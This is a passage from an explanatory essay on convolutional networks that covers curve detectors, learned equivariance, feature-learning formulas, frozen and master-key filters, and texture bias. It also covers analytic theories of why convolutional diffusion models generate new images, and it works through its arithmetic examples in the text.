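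Stronger evidence comes from predicting a unit's responses and then testing the prediction. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how the unit had responded. The categories separated cleanly by strength of response. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output, and many of the other images that activated it contained faint curves that he had missed. Simple drawings of curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness made little difference. However, the detector is fragile, as barely visible changes in a drawn curve's angle or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations.

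### From edges to object parts

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers by what they seem to detect.

| Layer | Typical patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | Edges at various angles, contrasts between two colours |
| 2 | Edges, whichever side is dark |
| 3 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| 4 | Longer curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
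| 5 | Boundaries of objects, spirals, partings in fur, crude small heads |

Most of the edge detectors in the first layer are Gabor filters, which consist of a few light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. They nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, and the second layer combines the two. For example, on the six-pixel signal 0, 2, 5, 5, 1, 0, a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour gives 0, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0 after ReLU, so it detects only rises. The same filter with its signs reversed gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 1, so it detects only falls. Adding the two outputs gives 0, 2, 3, 0, 4, 1, which marks every edge.

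Later layers build larger patterns in the same way. Curve detectors combine short edges at gradually changing angles, and circle detectors combine curves. The boundary detectors in the fifth layer respond to several signs that one object ends and another begins, such as a change of colour or a change from fine to coarse texture.

Zeiler and Fergus traced the sequence through the higher layers of their own network. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh and to printed text, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a similar progression in InceptionV1, from edges to textures,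 patterns and then parts of objects.

These categories are less certain than they look in a table. Olah and colleagues call them ad hoc, suspect that only some are real, and spent no more than a few minutes on many of the units.

Even so, the early layers detect edges, curves and fur, which can appear anywhere in a photograph, and this fits the premise that Le Cun and colleagues used to defend weight sharing. It also fits the experiments by Pogodin and colleagues and by Elsayed and colleagues, in which giving up weight sharing hurt performance especially in the first layer. But we can't tell from a convolutional network's filters how much worse a locally connected network's filters would have been.

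Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. They saw aliasing in the second layer and traced it to the first layer's stride of four. Reducing that stride to two and the first layer's filters from 11×11 to 7×7 removed the visible aliasing and made the network more accurate.

### Rotated copies that nobody built in

The curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues tested is one of ten in the same layer. Each responds to curves at a different angle, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one detector, that detector's response weakened and the next one's grew stronger.

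In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah and colleagues describe this as a form of equivariance. Let f(x) be the list of the ten detectors' responses at one position, R a rotation of the image around that position by a tenth of a turn, and S the operation that moves every response to the next place in the list. Then, approximately,

f(Rx) = S f(x).

This has the form of Kondor and Trivedi's general definition, in which the operation on the output can differ from the one on the input. The architecture guarantees the corresponding equation for shifts, but not this one. InceptionV1 shares weights across positions but not across angles, so it had to learn each of the ten curve detectors separately.

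The connections between layers have the same symmetry. A late curve detector has positive weights from early curve detectors at the same angle and negative weights from those facing the opposite way, and this pattern of weights rotates with the curve. Other families contain copies that differ in size or colour. In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer, and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dogs' snouts facing left and right, become more common. Photographs seldom show dogs upside down, so this is roughly what training on photographs should produce.

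Olah and colleagues point out that a fully connected network trained on images learns Gabor filters at different positions, angles and sizes. Convolution removes the need for copies at different positions, but a convolutional network still learns copies at different angles and sizes. These families of filters support the idea behind weight sharing, that the same pattern is useful in many transformed versions. They also show that a network can learn a symmetry from data when it isn't built into the architecture, as vision transformers do with shifts.

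Olah and colleagues tested the effect of building in rotation by training a network in which half of the units came in 16 rotated copies. It learned detectors for curves, boundaries and fur much like those in InceptionV1, which is a good sign that the families are real. Its accuracy was very poor, but they had not tried to tune it, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether rotational weight sharing helps a network generalise.

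Having rotated copies of a filter does not make a classifier invariant to rotation, because the later layers must also treat the copies' responses alike. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted, resized and rotated five example images, their network's output was stable under shifting and resizing but generally not under rotation.

### Where edge detectors come from

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose a formula for what a layer's filters learn. It extends an earlier account of fully connected networks, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). In a trained convolutional network,

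WᵀW ∝ Σₓ Σₚ gₚ(x) gₚ(x)ᵀ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each row of the matrix W contains the weights of one filter. The entry of WᵀW in row a and column b is the product of a filter's weights a and b, added up over all the filters. This is the covariance of the filters, without the usual subtraction of the mean. On the right, x runs over the training images and p over the positions in the layer's input. The gradient gₚ(x) says how much the network's output would change if each number in the patch at position p changed slightly. Multiplying every entry of the gradient by every other entry gives a matrix called the outer product.

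In words, the filters give most weight to the directions in a patch that most affect the output.

For example, a network could take the six-pixel signal from before and output half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Its only filter has the weights −1 and 1. If the two pixels in a patch differ by d, the gradient with respect to that patch is (−d, d), and the outer product has the rows (d², −d²) and (−d², d²). The differences are 0, 2, 3, 0, −4 and −1, and their squares add up to 30.

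| Filters | Covariance of the filters | Sum of the gradient products |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (30, −30), (−30, 30) |
| (−1, 1) and an unused filter (1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (30, −30), (−30, 30) |

With one filter, the matrices are always proportional. In the second row, the layer has another filter that measures brightness, but the rest of the network ignores it. This filter changes the covariance but not the gradients, so the matrices are no longer proportional. The formula therefore holds only if training does not leave large weights on patterns that the output ignores.

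Beaglehole and colleagues tested the formula on AlexNet and on all the standard VGG and residual networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.9 in most cases, including every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13. In residual networks, the correlations were lower before training, so the architecture alone does not explain the agreement. But correlation is a looser test than proportionality because it ignores a constant added to every entry. That is why the two matrices in the second row of the table have a correlation of exactly 1. A perfect correlation is much easier to get with matrices this small than with large ones.

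They also proved the formula for one step of gradient descent, assuming that the layer's weights start at zero and that all positions initially affect the output equally. After that step, every filter is a multiple of the same list of numbers, the sum of all training patches weighted by their images' labels. Both sides of the formula are then proportional to the outer product of this list with itself.

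The proof does not explain edge detectors, however. If the image wraps around and the stride is one, each weight in a filter is multiplied by every pixel in its colour channel exactly once. The sum of the patches therefore has the same value at every position in a colour channel, so the first step produces a flat filter that measures average colour. Edge detectors must come from later steps, where the evidence for the formula is experimental.

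The best such evidence comes from models that are not neural networks. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a kernel method that compares images patch by patch, then calculated the sum of gradient products. They used the resulting matrix to transform every patch, retrained the kernel method, and repeated the process. After training on the house numbers of SVHN, the matrix picked out edges at several angles. The same matrix also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs, which are much larger and show quite different things. Edge detectors can therefore come from the images and the task, without gradient descent adjusting any filters.

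A deeper version repeats the procedure layer by layer. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of these methods and of a small network with three convolutional layers. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Fixed kernel | Learned patches | Learned patches, several layers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.38 | 85.02 | 87.28 | 84.48 |
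| CIFAR-10 | 67.74 | 67.97 | 67.97 | 64.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64 | 37.64 | 37.64 | 29.78 |
| GTSRB | 91.76 | 93.02 | 93.02 | 93.35 |
| EMNIST | 86.01 | 86.73 | 87.60 | 88.35 |

Learning what to look for in a patch helped a lot on SVHN and hardly at all on the CIFAR photographs. It helped most when digits appeared at random positions in a large noisy image, because the learned matrix suppresses the noise.

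Weight sharing appears in the formula as the sum over positions. Every patch of a 32×32 image contributes to the same matrix, so one image supplies about a thousand patches. The natural equivalent for a locally connected network would be a separate matrix for each position, with each image contributing one patch to each matrix. This difference suggests how weight sharing might speed up the learning of edge detectors, but Beaglehole and colleagues did not test separate matrices, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

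### Networks with random filters

*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) reports that different networks trained on ImageNet learn very similar filters in their first layer. It also reports that freezing the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights, then training the rest on CIFAR-10, made almost no difference to accuracy in the deeper networks. Evidently, a network does not always need a pattern that training reliably produces.

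Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, went further and froze every filter larger than 1×1. They trained everything else, including the pointwise convolutions, whose 1×1 filters mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. On CIFAR-10, a frozen 50-layer residual network was less than two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, while networks with 14, 18 or 34 layers lost at least 16 points. On ImageNet, the 18-layer network lost 35 points and the others lost between 3 and 8.

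The networks that did well have pointwise layers straight after their larger filters, and a pointwise layer can combine random filters into new ones. Suppose the random filters are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Adding 0.6 times the first filter's response to −0.8 times the second's gives the same result as applying the filter (1, −1), which is an edge detector. In real networks, a nonlinear function or a normalisation step usually comes between the two layers, so the equivalence is only approximate.

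Gavrikov and Keuper inserted pointwise layers directly after the 3×3 filters of an 18-layer residual network and varied the number of random filters per output channel. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, from single runs.

| 3×3 filters per output channel | Frozen random filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no added layers | 37.85 | 72.60 |
| 1 | 61.28 | 71.82 |
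| 8 | 71.30 | 71.88 |
| 64 | 72.46 | 71.94 |

Freezing the random filters did not hurt performance when there were enough of them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with 128 frozen filters per output channel did slightly better than ordinary ones, which Gavrikov and Keuper attribute to less overfitting.

This does not mean that the network can do without learned spatial patterns. A 3×3 filter on c channels has 9c weights, so 9c random filters are almost always enough to build any such filter exactly. A layer with as many outputs as inputs reaches that number at nine random filters per output. From that point on, the frozen network can form every filter that the ordinary one can, and training chooses among them by learning how to combine the random filters.

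On CIFAR-10, freezing the filters hurt performance more as their size increased from 3×3 to 9×9, although enough extra combinations again made up for it. Large learned filters vary mostly in their central weights and stay nearly constant further out, whereas combinations of random filters vary equally everywhere. Training made the large filters more local than they had to be, which is further evidence that locality suits photographs.

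All these networks still share weights, in the pointwise layers as well as the frozen ones, which is the important point for the equivariance explanation. We should expect these results if the architecture matters more than the exact filters. But the results don't show how much weight sharing and locality each contribute, because Gavrikov and Keuper did not freeze the filters of a locally connected network.

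### A few patterns, used everywhere

Many modern convolutional networks split a convolution into two layers. A depthwise layer applies one spatial filter to each channel, and a pointwise layer then mixes the channels. With 3×3 filters and 64 channels in and out, the two layers have 576 + 4,096 = 4,672 weights, compared with 36,864 for an ordinary convolutional layer. The depthwise filters are also easier to study, since each is a single small grid of weights.

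*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) examined millions of these filters. The researchers trained a network to compress each filter into a single number and reconstruct the filter from it, so that similar filters received similar numbers. Most filters fell into a handful of types. One is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one, which responds to a light spot on a dark background. Others include its negative, its first derivative (an edge-like pattern), its second derivative (a stripe-like pattern), and crosses. These types appeared in all layers, including the deepest. Filters from ordinary networks such as VGG did not fall into clear types, probably because each also does part of the channel mixing.

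The scheme fitted 97% of the filters in a small version of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, but only 57% in another design, ConvMixer. The criterion was fairly loose. A filter counted if its cosine similarity to a reconstruction was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. But unrelated 7×7 filters would be close to 90 degrees apart, so chance does not explain the agreement.

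In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee and colleagues reduced the types to eight fixed filters. They started with 50 candidates, repeatedly dropped the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and refined the remaining filters with a second search. They replaced each filter f in trained networks with a·m + b, where m is one of the eight and a and b are chosen to fit f as closely as possible. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, without retraining.

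| Network | Filters | Original | Eight selected | Eight random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 76.7 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 0.1 |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |

The search used only the first of these networks, so the results for the other two test how general the eight filters are. The random filters do badly because the rest of the network could not adapt to them, whereas it could in Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments. Networks trained from the start with the eight filters frozen reached over 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

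The patterns closely match Gaussians, their differences and their derivatives. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the patterns with idealised versions from scale-space theory, which describes images mathematically at different levels of blur. A reduced ConvNeXt with eight such filters was almost as accurate as one with filters trained from scratch. Babaiee and colleagues note that, in this theory, Gaussian derivatives are the only filters that satisfy two requirements: all directions count equally and, roughly, blurring creates no new detail. Symmetry under shifts requires a layer to be a convolution but doesn't determine its filter. Further symmetries may partly determine it.

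If the same patterns are useful everywhere, filters should also transfer from one task to another. A 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues suggested that filters in deep layers transfer poorly. They trained a network on the man-made objects in ImageNet, froze its first layers and trained the rest on natural objects. The more layers they froze, the worse the network did. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with the depthwise filters of ConvNeXt. Freezing all of these filters gave an accuracy of 86.9%, the same as for a network trained only on natural objects. Shuffling the filters between layers lowered it to 86.2%, and using only the filters from the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, gave 86.9% again.

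They also moved filters between datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt on 37 breeds of cats and dogs when its depthwise filters were copied from networks trained on other images and kept frozen.

| Source of the filters | Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 56.0 |
| Food | 75,000 | 61.9 |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 50,000 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.8 |
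| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 60.0 |
| The same cats and dogs | 4,000 | 52.4 |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 45.2 |

Filters learned from sketches, which show no fur, worked better for telling cat and dog breeds apart than filters learned from the cat and dog images. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that larger datasets produce better filters regardless of what the images show. That holds for most pairs of datasets, but ImageNet ranks only fifth in this table.

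Freezing the pointwise weights instead lowered accuracy even when the source and target were the same dataset, from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that frozen pointwise weights make the rest of the network hard to train, so the drop does not prove that those weights are specific to one task.

In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the 6,624 7×7 filters contain about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights, or just over 1%. If eight standard patterns can nearly replace these filters, there is little about them to learn from examples. The network mostly learns how to combine channels, and it uses the same pointwise weights to do this at every position. If weight sharing greatly reduces the number of examples such a network needs, the reduction therefore probably comes from sharing the pointwise weights. Vision transformers share similar weights, which may be one reason they can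 do without small filters.

### Small patches, textures and shapes

A network can classify images well without using the arrangement of an object's parts, even though the sequence from edges to object parts suggests that it recognises a dog by assembling its parts in the right arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with BagNet, a variant of the 50-layer residual network that classifies an image by the small patches it contains, regardless of where they are.

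BagNet's top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet test images when it used patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of a 224×224 photograph. BagNet matched AlexNet with patches of 17×17 pixels. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks outperform older methods that counted local features mostly because of better fine-tuning, and that the two may reach decisions in similar ways.

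BagNet, like the small network described earlier that combines short filters with global pooling, has weight sharing, locality and pooling but ignores how the patches fit together. Its success shows how well a network with these three properties can do on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, and that such a network can easily tolerate parts moving. It does not show that ordinary networks ignore arrangement. Zeiler and Fergus found some evidence that ordinary networks at least do not ignore object parts. Covering the same eye or the nose in five pictures of dogs changed the fifth layer's responses more consistently than covering random areas did, though five pictures are very few.

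In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and their colleagues tested ordinary networks on images whose texture and shape belong to different classes. Given an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard 50-layer residual network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. People generally classify such images by shape. The same network learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which local texture is a poor guide to the class.

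An equivariant network with pooling is well suited to detecting textures. Fur looks much the same all over an animal, so a single shared filter responds to it in many places, and averaging those responses gives a strong signal wherever the animal is in the image. Detecting a shape requires several different responses in a particular arrangement. The texture bias could therefore be a side effect of the same properties that let the network learn from fewer examples. But weight sharing does not make this bias inevitable, since training on the stylised images changed what the network learned without changing its architecture.

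The architecture may still influence the balance. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) tries to encourage the use of shape by spreading out the positions that each maximum covers in the pooling layers.

Whether texture is the wrong feature to learn depends on which images the network must generalise to. New photographs from the same source as the training images show elephants with elephant skin, so a network that recognises the skin will classify most of them correctly. It will fail on a drawing or a statue of an elephant. Translation equivariance does not prevent this, because moving an elephant across the picture does not change its skin.

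## Does equivariance explain the new images that convolutional generators make?

Convolutional networks can produce images as well as classify them, and many of the images they produce differ from everything in the training set. Making plausible new images is a form of generalisation. Researchers can study it precisely because they can calculate the best possible output under a given restriction, such as locality, and compare it pixel by pixel with a trained network's output.

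These generators are diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to training images and have the network estimate each clean image from its noisy version, at every noise level from slight to overwhelming. To generate an image, they start with pure noise, move it a small step towards the network's estimate of a clean image, and repeat this at lower and lower noise levels. The network is often a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its feature maps in several stages and then enlarges them back to the size of the image.

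### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Apart from a rescaling, the noisy image is y = x + σε, where x is a training image, ε is Gaussian noise with variance one in each pixel, and σ is the noise level. Training minimises the squared error. The best estimate is therefore an average of the training images xᵢ, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source of y:

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

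Suppose the squared distance from y is 3 to one training image and 4 to another. At σ = 1, the nearer image has 1.65 times the weight of the other, and the estimate is a blend of the two. At σ = 0.1, the nearer image has about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight, so the estimate is practically a copy of that image. The process therefore ends at a training image as the noise level falls.

A network that met its training objective perfectly would therefore never produce anything new. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) proposed that locality and equivariance prevent convolutional networks from computing this ideal denoiser, and worked out the best denoiser under each restriction.

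### The best denoiser under each restriction

Suppose first that the estimate for pixel q can depend only on a square patch of y around q. The best estimate is still a weighted average over the training images. Because the noise in different pixels is independent, the pixels outside the patch simply drop out of the distance:

D(y)(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ(q) xᵢ(q), with wᵢ(q) proportional to exp(−‖y[q] − xᵢ[q]‖² / 2σ²)

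Here y[q] and xᵢ[q] are the patches around q in the two images. Each pixel now has its own weights, so one corner of the picture can end up matching one training image while the opposite corner matches another.

Equivariance adds the requirement that the denoiser apply the same function to the patch at every position. This function has to minimise the error summed over all positions, so it cannot take account of where a patch is. The average then runs over every position p in every training image:

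D(y)(q) = Σᵢ Σₚ wᵢₚ(q) xᵢ(p), with wᵢₚ(q) proportional to exp(−‖y[q] − xᵢ[p]‖² / 2σ²)

For CIFAR-10 images that wrap around at the edges, 50,000 × 1,024 = 51.2 million patches are available for each pixel, instead of 50,000.

Equivariance without locality achieves much less. Kamb and Ganguli proved that the best denoiser constrained only to be equivariant is the ideal denoiser for a training set that includes all shifted copies of its images, much as Mei and colleagues found for kernel methods. This denoiser can produce only shifted copies of training images.

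*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) extends the formula to networks that reconstruct images from incomplete or distorted measurements. Without locality, every reconstruction is a weighted average of whole training images or their shifted copies, whereas a reconstruction with locality is assembled from patches of training images and need not be such an average.

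### New combinations from two tiny images

Kamb and Ganguli's smallest example has two training images, one black and one white, and a denoiser with 3×3 patches. They proved that if the denoising process settles, each pixel takes the value at the centre of the training patch closest to its own patch. In this example, each pixel must have the majority colour of its 3×3 patch, and many black-and-white mosaics meet this condition.

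We can count the possible results in one dimension. In a signal of six pixels that wraps around, with patches of three pixels, each pixel must have the majority colour of its patch, so at least one of its neighbours must have the same colour. Of the 64 possible signals, 20 meet this condition, and 18 of them are new. With 20 pixels, there are 15,126 possible results from the same two training images.

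Equivariance adds nothing here, because a uniform image looks the same after a shift. It makes a difference if the training set is the single signal 000111. A local denoiser without equivariance has only one patch available at each position, so it reproduces that signal. With equivariance, it can use the patches 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100 at any position, and these combine to form the same 20 signals as before.

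| Restriction on the denoiser | Possible results from 000000 and 111111 | Possible results from 000111 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Equivariance | 2 | 6 |
| Locality | 20 | 1 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

The same approach works with a single photograph. *Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a denoiser from the patches of one image, without training a network. The denoiser generates new images that are as good as or better than those of a leading single-image diffusion model that takes eight hours to train.

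*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar result for diffusion models in which each pixel takes one of a fixed set of values. It describes the benefit of locality as a smaller space for the training data to cover. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28×28 pixels and 512 possible 3×3 patches. A modest training set can therefore include nearly every patch that matters, but only a tiny fraction of the images.

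### Predicting a network's images one by one

Kamb and Ganguli tested their formulas on two convolutional networks, a U-Net and a small residual network. They gave the formula and the trained network the same initial noise and compared the resulting images. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 means the pixel values match perfectly. The last column is for the ideal denoiser, which copies training images.

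| Images | Network | Locality and equivariance | Locality only | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | Residual | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST | Residual | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
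| CelebA | Residual | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | Residual, wrap-around | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual, wrap-around | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

These predictions are very accurate for formulas with no trained weights. Most of the improvement over the ideal denoiser comes from locality. On CIFAR-10, locality raises the U-Net's figure from 0.41 to 0.87, and equivariance adds only 0.03. Equivariance matters more for the residual networks, where it adds between 0.05 and 0.12 with ordinary padding. It matters most for the wrap-around network trained on MNIST, the only case where it adds more than locality does.

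The formulas even reproduce the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generate trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often generates the same garment from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop into legs or sleeves independently.

However, the theory does not predict the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli chose it at each noise level to match the trained network as closely as possible. It was large at the start of generation and shrank to 3×3 by the end. The agreement also depends on how many steps the network's generation process is divided into. With 20 steps instead of 150, the U-Net's figure on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82, a drop they could not explain.

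### Borders, faces and attention

Zero padding reveals a pixel's position near the border, as it does in classifiers. Kamb and Ganguli therefore adjusted the equivariant formula for networks with zero padding. A patch that overlaps an edge can match only training patches at the same distance from that edge, and a patch that overlaps a corner only those from the same place. An interior patch can still match training patches from anywhere in the interior.

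These borders help the networks produce recognisable objects. With wrap-around padding, which removes the borders, the residual network trained on MNIST produced images that looked more like textures and less like digits. The formula without borders did the same.

On CelebA, the U-Net lost almost all of its equivariance, and the local-only formula predicted its faces better than the equivariant formula did, with an r² of 0.90 compared with 0.85. The U-Net's receptive field can cover the whole 32×32 image, so it can infer every pixel's position from the borders, which is useful for CelebA's aligned faces. The residual network's receptive field is at most 17×17 pixels, so it has no information about position near the centre of the image. Its faces were less well structured, and the equivariant formula predicted them better.

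Many diffusion models also contain self-attention layers, which break the assumption of locality. For a U-Net with self-attention trained on CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the network's images with a median r² of 0.77, with or without equivariance, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Most often, the network's image resembled the formula's patchwork but contained a coherent object against a smoother background. The theory does not explain how attention produces such objects.

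*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* describes an early and a late stage of generation, separated by a short transition in which local denoisers necessarily fail. Experiments on MNIST located this transition. Small local networks might therefore be enough for most of the process, with a network that uses information from the whole image needed only during the transition.

### Does locality come from the network or from the images?

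*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that networks with different designs depart from the ideal denoiser in similar ways, and it approximates these networks with a patch-based denoiser that has no equivariance. The similarity is a little surprising if the departures come from the architecture. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the departures come mainly from the training images.

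Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser whose output is a linear function of its input. The filter splits an image into principal components, the patterns that best summarise the correlations between pixels, and multiplies each one by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is the variance of that pattern in the training set and σ² is the variance of the noise. The filter therefore leaves patterns that are strong compared with the noise almost unchanged and suppresses the weak ones.

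An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how this produces locality. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The two patterns are the pixels' sum and difference, each divided by √2, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. The table shows the weight the filter gives each noisy pixel when it estimates the first pixel.

| Noise variance σ² | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
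|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The neighbour provides useful evidence when the noise is strong, but the pixel's own value is nearly enough when the noise is weak. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour would have no weight at any noise level. In varied photographs, correlations are strongest between nearby pixels, so the best linear denoiser relies on a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise level falls. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this pattern in trained networks.

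Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly each output pixel of a trained network depends on each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar patterns of dependence, and both resembled the Wiener filter's, even though the transformer's attention covers the whole image. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the patterns were not local and differed between output pixels. For example, a pixel near one eye also depended on the other eye.

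In their most direct test, they added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. Because all the pixels in the W now varied together, the network's pattern of dependence took the shape of a W. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use distant pixels when they are informative in the training images. Fully connected networks can also learn local filters from the statistics of their training images.

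Lukoianov and colleagues also replaced the square patches in the local formula with regions calculated from the Wiener filter. These regions can have any shape and differ from pixel to pixel. The table shows how well several methods predicted the images made by a U-Net without attention. Its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they come from a different network and use a version of r² that can be negative.

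| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new formula made the best predictions of the four on all three datasets, without any patch sizes fitted to the network. Allowing its patches to come from any position did not improve the predictions and made them slower to compute. This is consistent with Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net results, to which equivariance contributed little. But four of the five datasets in the study consist of centred objects, where a patch's position is informative, so the comparison does not favour equivariance.

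The gap between the last two rows is large, especially on MNIST, so other factors may also be involved. The Wiener filter uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. It also depends on the training images alone, so it cannot explain why two networks trained on the same images might behave differently.

### The same faces, different networks

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) tested this by training U-Net variants on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generating images from the same initial noise.

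| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Standard, with wrap-around padding | Images that ignore the usual positions of facial features |

The networks were all trained on the same images, so the statistics of those images cannot explain the differences. Locality does not fully explain them either, because the standard network and the last two variants have the same receptive field. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its architecture's biases match the images it is meant to produce.

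Two of these results bear on equivariance. The network with four pooling layers mostly copied training images, even though it still shared its weights across positions. Wrap-around padding brings the standard network closer to exact equivariance by removing the borders, but with it the network generated images that lacked the usual arrangement of facial features.

Networks without convolution can produce new images. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks on the 1,000 faces. A network with hidden layers of 1,000 units reproduced training images, while networks with 500 or 100 units produced new images that had lost some detail. A network can therefore fail to copy its training images simply because it is too small to store them. These experiments used very few images and relied mainly on visual comparison, so they are weak evidence of how much each factor matters in a large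 diffusion model.

### Restoring an image without a training set

Earlier evidence for a bias in the architecture comes from *Deep Image Prior* (2017), which uses no training set whose statistics a network could learn. The method starts with a single damaged image and a convolutional generator with random weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the generator's output, computed from a fixed random input, resembles the damaged image. If the process stops early enough, the output is a cleaner version of the image.

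The method performed well for one that learns from no other images. According to a summary in *DeepRED* (2019), it removed noise slightly less well than CBM3D, a strong hand-designed method. It increased image resolution much better than simple interpolation did, but less well than networks trained on large datasets.

*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) demonstrates that early stopping works because the generator fits a natural image much faster than noise. Part of its analysis uses a simplified generator whose only spatial filters are fixed, so the network can have this bias without learning its filters. The bias is easier to explain by locality than by equivariance. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image tend to be alike, but translation symmetry gives no reason to expect this, since pure noise also has the same statistics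 at every position.

Weight sharing may still contribute. *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters* (2020) connects very wide convolutional networks trained on one noisy image to non-local filtering, an older technique that replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surrounding patches look similar, wherever they are in the image. The local and equivariant denoiser does much the same with patches from a training set. However, the connection does not fully explain the results of the deep image prior.
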